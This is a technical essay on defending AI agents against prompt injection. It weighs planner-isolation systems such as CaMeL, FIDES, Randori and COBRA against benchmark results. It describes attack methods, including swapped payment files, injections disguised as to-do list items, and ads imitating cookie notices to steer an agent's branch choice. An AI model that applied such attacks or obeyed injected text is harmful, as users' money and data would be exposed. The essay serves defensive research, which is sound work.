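Suppose an employee gives the shop's agent a supplier's letter and asks it to do what the letter says. A planner that never reads the letter can't know which tools to call. This difficulty follows from a short argument:

1. Separation gives untrusted text no say in which action an agent takes.
2. Some legitimate tasks give it that say.
3. For those tasks, a system must refuse, ask a person or let the text through.

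The first premise is too strong because, as Peters-Gill and colleagues explain, untrusted data can still determine which of its planned branches a CaMeL agent takes. A plan with a branch for every tool, like the one CaMeL's planner wrote when told to follow a file precisely, provides very little protection. The text's influence on the agent's actions depends on how narrow the plan is.

### How common such tasks are

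Costa and colleagues define the second premise's tasks formally. Let *S*(*d*) be the set of all sequences of tool calls and final answers that solve a task when the agent's data sources contain *d*. The task is data-independent if

⋂ *S*(*d*) ≠ ∅

where the intersection covers every possible *d*. In other words, one sequence works whatever the data contains. Sending a colleague a summary of three emails qualifies, because the planner can pass on the summary unseen. Creating a calendar event only if an email requests a meeting does not.

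By this definition, about 20 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks are data-dependent (5% of office tasks, 10% of travel tasks and over 40% of banking and workplace-chat tasks). Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) count only six that require an agent to plan dynamically in *AgentDyn*. The counts probably differ because some data-dependent tasks need only a yes-or-no answer, which a branching plan can anticipate. On either count, a defence can fail all of these tasks and still score well on AgentDojo.

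Li and colleagues therefore wrote 60 tasks that all require the agent to adapt its plan and to use a helpful instruction from a third party, such as a checkout page's request to log in first. They tested defences against AgentDojo's standard fixed attack:

| Defence | Model | Utility without attacks | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | GPT-4o | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| PIGuard, a filter for injected instructions | GPT-4o | 10.0% | 1.7% |
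| Progent | GPT-4o | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT, which plans first and has a model check later changes | GPT-4o | 30.0% | 0.8% |
| CaMeL | GPT-4o | 0% | 0% |
| Training against injection | Meta SecAlign 70B | 55.0% | 9.0% |

CaMeL also completed no tasks with the other three models in the main comparison. This is strong evidence that a fixed plan can't handle this kind of task, but it doesn't show how often users make such requests, because every task was chosen to be one. The agents also had instructions not to ask for confirmation, which removed one of the three options in the argument. SecAlign's result looks like the best compromise, although adaptive attacks have succeeded against that model 96% of the time.

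Other work supports the premise. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) points out that discovering an approval or an expired authorization partway through a job can legitimately change what an agent should do next. *No More, No Less* (2026) tested six injection defences on three command-line agents. All six made the agents less likely to follow irrelevant instructions but generally also suppressed useful cues.

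### The payment file and the semantic limit

Both successful attacks on Randori involved the same AgentDojo banking task. The agent must make the payment described in a text file, and the attacker replaces the file's contents with a different payment request. The original and replacement text both contain payment instructions and are both labeled "untrusted", so a check that uses only the program and its labels must either allow both payments or block both.

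To tell the files apart, the agent would have to judge what they mean. Garby and colleagues call this attack "semantic in nature" and consider it out of scope for information-flow control. Without endorsement, Randori blocked the attack, but it also couldn't do three of the 16 banking tasks, because these require a sensitive action based on an untrusted file. FIDES also blocks most legitimate tasks of this kind, and Costa and colleagues describe those failures as intended.

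Garby and colleagues argue that the limit is general because four independently designed systems, Randori, CaMeL, TACIT and FIDES, have trouble with the same few cases. However, no case troubles all four. Only Randori and CaMeL have trouble with the payment file, which CaMeL's designers place outside their threat model. CaMeL, TACIT and FIDES have trouble with a case in which an agent quotes hotel reviews.

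The hotel case is largely a result of how AgentDojo scores attacks. If a review contains the attacker's sentence and the agent quotes it, a text match counts the attack as successful, even though the agent's actions haven't changed. When Costa and colleagues checked results by hand, they found that AgentDojo had also counted some attacks as successful after a policy blocked the tool call, and others where the policy permitted the action. With policies on, AgentDojo reported three successful attacks on FIDES, none of which they considered real.

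The agreement between the four systems is therefore weaker evidence than it appears. Better scoring would remove the hotel case, although a false review could still mislead the person reading the quotation. It wouldn't remove the payment case, where the limit comes from the two files having the same label.

More informative labels could sometimes help. If the file store recorded that the user wrote one version and a stranger wrote the other, code could distinguish them. The shop could check that a letter came through a supplier's verified account. This would stop a stranger from impersonating the supplier, but it would not protect against a dishonest supplier or a thief who had taken over the account.

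### Endorsing a value in advance

The risk of endorsing an untrusted value depends on the value. A sender can do little with an endorsed category from a short list, but if the shop endorses an account number from a file, whoever wrote the file can choose where the money goes.

Randori's planner chooses its endorsements before an injected instruction can request one. But Garby and colleagues acknowledge that nothing stops the planner from endorsing too much. The shop's programmers should write the endorsements themselves and limit each to one purpose. For example, an endorsed category could select a reply template but not approve a refund.

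Costa and colleagues mention that a document could be relabelled as trusted after an injection classifier has checked it, but warn against weakening the guarantees too far. Relabelling would be risky for the payment file, because a fraudulent payment request needn't contain suspicious wording. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* reports a test with pairs of professional emails that differed in one clause. The classifier Prompt Guard 2 scored 0.59 at telling them apart, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

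### Defining the task more narrowly

Users can also leave less for the text to decide. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, sort AgentDojo's tasks into three kinds:

| Kind of request | Example | What the untrusted text supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Fully specified | Change my address to the one given here | Nothing that the action needs |
| Parameters open | Pay the bill in this file | The amount and the payee |
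| Action open | Do everything on the to-do list at this web address | The actions and their details |

AgentDojo's fixed attack succeeded against undefended GPT-4o-mini in 87.5% of action-open cases, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% for the other two kinds. AutoDojo also revises attacks automatically, based only on which attempts succeeded. Against PIGuard, the revised attacks worked in 54.2% of action-open cases and 17.3% of fully specified ones. When the user has told the agent to do whatever a list says, an attacker can write the injection as an ordinary list item, which gives a filter little to detect.

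Progent, DRIFT and a third system, ROPE, kept the attack success rate at or below 11% for every kind of request. But on many action-open tasks, Progent and DRIFT allowed only tools that read data. This restriction prevents an agent from sending money to an attacker, but also from paying a bill on the user's list.

The employee with the supplier's letter could instead ask the agent to pay the invoice in the letter, up to 200, using the account number in the shop's records. The letter would then determine only the amount. This follows the principle in *On Task, Off Track* (2026) that untrusted content may guide a task but can't by itself authorize a departure from it.

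The attacker can still inflate the amount up to the limit. Ma and colleagues compared different tasks rather than two wordings of the same task, so their figures don't show how much rewording would help. The employee also has to know roughly what the letter asks for, which makes delegation less useful.

Sometimes an agent can use trusted data instead. In one banking task, the agent must change the user's password if it finds a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the transaction descriptions, which outsiders can write, and the planner decided using trusted fields such as the amount. Costa and colleagues consider this a model error because the model should have inspected the descriptions, but an attacker's text had no influence on the decision.

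### Branch steering

A planner can prepare for several possibilities and let untrusted data select one. An attacker can manipulate that selection, which *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* calls "branch steering". The problem is especially serious for agents that operate a computer by viewing its screen and clicking. Their planner has no access to the screen, so it has to anticipate login pages, cookie notices and failed clicks. The study's plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with fewer than four for AgentDojo tasks.

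In one of the study's attacks, an advertisement imitates a cookie notice. The plan already includes a step for closing such notices, so the agent clicks the advertisement and opens the attacker's website. The attacker causes the reader model to misidentify part of the page without adding any instruction.

*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) measured the problem with a benchmark of 101 tasks. In the 74 attack configurations that both systems could run, attacks succeeded 67 times against an ordinary agent and 65 times against CaMeL-NOVA, which follows a fixed branching plan, so fixing the plan gave almost no protection here. The test was hard for CaMeL-NOVA, which runs without CaMeL's data policies because a click has no fixed meaning for a policy to check. CaMeL-NOVA did stop all 51 attacks from another benchmark, OS-Harm,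 in which the attacker tried to introduce new actions.

Zingrillo and colleagues' remedy, COBRA, limits what each branch may do:

1. The planner writes a branching program before any untrusted text arrives.
2. A second trusted model call lists the websites, tools and values that each branch may use.
3. An interpreter runs the program and selects branches using the reader's observations.
4. Proxies outside the models check each web request and MCP tool call against the current branch's limits, which change when the agent enters another branch.

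COBRA stopped all 199 attacks in the full benchmark. When the researchers turned off the protection that each group of attacks targeted, 174 succeeded. COBRA wrongly blocked legitimate actions in four of 138 runs without attacks. But the same team designed the benchmark and the defence, so the tests closely match COBRA's protections. In a separate check of 30 cases, the model wrote correct limits in 28. In one of the other two cases, the limits were too strict, and in the other they would have allowed an unauthorized operation.

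COBRA can't verify that the condition for entering a branch is true. It also doesn't limit how many times an agent repeats a permitted operation, or evaluate the meaning of free text. If it has no approved list of a website's operations, it can restrict only which sites the agent contacts. In one test, all 14 attacks that misused a permitted site succeeded under that restriction alone, and none did once COBRA had the lists.

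As with typed values, the shop's programmers should therefore examine every branch as if an attacker had chosen it. If a false damage report could lead to a refund larger than the shop is willing to lose, that branch needs a lower refund limit or a manager's approval.

### Asking the user

COBRA can prompt for missing information before it fixes the plan. If a request to ship an order leaves out the address, for example, the planner prompts for it instead of taking it from an untrusted record. It did so in 20 of 22 cases with missing information, and in none of the 11 cases where the request was complete.

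In a follow-up test, a simulated user answered the questions. When the user supplied the missing value, COBRA completed 10 of 11 tasks without an attack. When the user authorized it to use the record instead, it completed none. No attack succeeded in either case. COBRA can therefore accept a decision from the user, but these tests provide no evidence that the user can delegate the decision to untrusted text.

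If the user is asked before the agent reads the untrusted text, an attacker can't influence the question, but the user has to know the answer already. If the user is asked afterwards, they can review a specific payment, but the attacker may have written the account number and the reason for paying. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* suggests confirmation dialogs that highlight where untrusted data came from and who would gain access to shared data. These details give the user something to check, but people who see many such dialogs may approve them out of habit.

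Ma and colleagues cite a finding that agents become much more susceptible to injection when they are trying to clarify an ambiguous request. The component that asks for clarification should therefore be one that hasn't read the untrusted text.

### What separation costs

A major drawback is that the agent completes fewer tasks. With GPT-4o, an ordinary agent without policies completed 98.8% of AgentDojo's banking tasks and 93.3% of its workplace-chat tasks, while FIDES with its policies on completed 52.5% and 47.6%. A stronger model can't recover tasks that the policy is meant to forbid, but it can reduce the part of the loss that came from poor handling of variables. With OpenAI's o1 and no policies, FIDES's overall utility was only 6.3% below the ordinary agent's.

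Computer-use agents also lose utility. On 361 tasks, with up to five attempts at each, Claude Sonnet 5 completed 51.0% as an ordinary agent and 38.8% when it filled both roles in COBRA. Kimi K2.5 fell from 42.1% to 25.5%. A small open model rose from 23.5% to 36.8% under COBRA, but only because GPT-5 did the planning.

Separation also adds delay. Each question to FIDES's reader requires another model call. The research version of FIDES also makes only one tool call at a time, although current models can request several at once. Costa and colleagues did not optimize it for speed, so some of this delay is avoidable.

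To add an MCP server to Microsoft's open-source labelling gateway, developers must describe the structure of each tool's output, write a function that determines its labels, and write or choose a policy. This work is manageable for the shop's few tools but much harder for an assistant that connects to hundreds of outside services. Microsoft suggests inferring simple rules from annotations that tools may already have, such as "read-only". That saves work but relies on the server's author to annotate the tools honestly.

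Zingrillo and colleagues built a crawler that lists a website's operations, and its lists covered everything needed for 18 of 25 browser tasks. A person would still have to review the lists and update them as sites change.

Some actions bypass the checks. COBRA's proxies don't intercept messages that an email program sends over its own protocol, or data that a desktop application writes directly to a disk. If the shop's agent could use such a program, the branch limits wouldn't apply to what it sent or wrote.

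### Adoption in products

In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, a May 2026 article for the security company Sophos, McKerchar wrote that no mainstream agent product had adopted CaMeL or the dual-LLM pattern, naming Claude Code, Cursor, Hermes, GitHub Copilot Agent and Gemini CLI. McKerchar also wrote that no production-grade version of CaMeL existed, and described pilot projects that failed because their agents were too constrained to be useful.

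On May 20, Microsoft announced the release of FIDES in Agent Framework, which meant developers no longer had to build the dual-LLM pattern from a research paper. The release doesn't contradict McKerchar, because the framework is a library for building agents and FIDES was off unless a developer enabled it.

Microsoft's later article describes experimental flow control in a finished product, the command-line programming agent GitHub Copilot CLI. Users have to turn it on with a feature flag. The agent then checks a combined label before certain tool calls, as in Agent Framework. GitHub's MCP server can supply the labels, marking files from public repositories as public and untrusted, and files from private repositories as private and trusted.

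This goes somewhat beyond the situation McKerchar described, but the checks cover only selected tools from GitHub's own server. Microsoft describes labels in Copilot CLI, but not a planner isolated from untrusted text. Sequrity AI documents a dual-LLM option in its API, so developers can get the pattern from a vendor, but this doesn't show how many use it.

Labels may also appeal to companies because they can catch honest mistakes. In Microsoft's example, Alex asks an agent to answer the emails in an inbox. Priya has sent Alex sales figures, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see them, has asked about them. Only Alex and Priya may read Priya's email, and only Alex and Marco may read Marco's, so only Alex may read a reply based on both. The agent therefore can't send that reply to Marco without approval, even though nobody has attacked the agent.

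Microsoft plans to work with the MCP community to add labels and policies to the standard. If other companies adopt them, the shop could receive a parcel-tracking tool with its labels already defined, but the shop's programmers would still have to decide whether to trust those labels.
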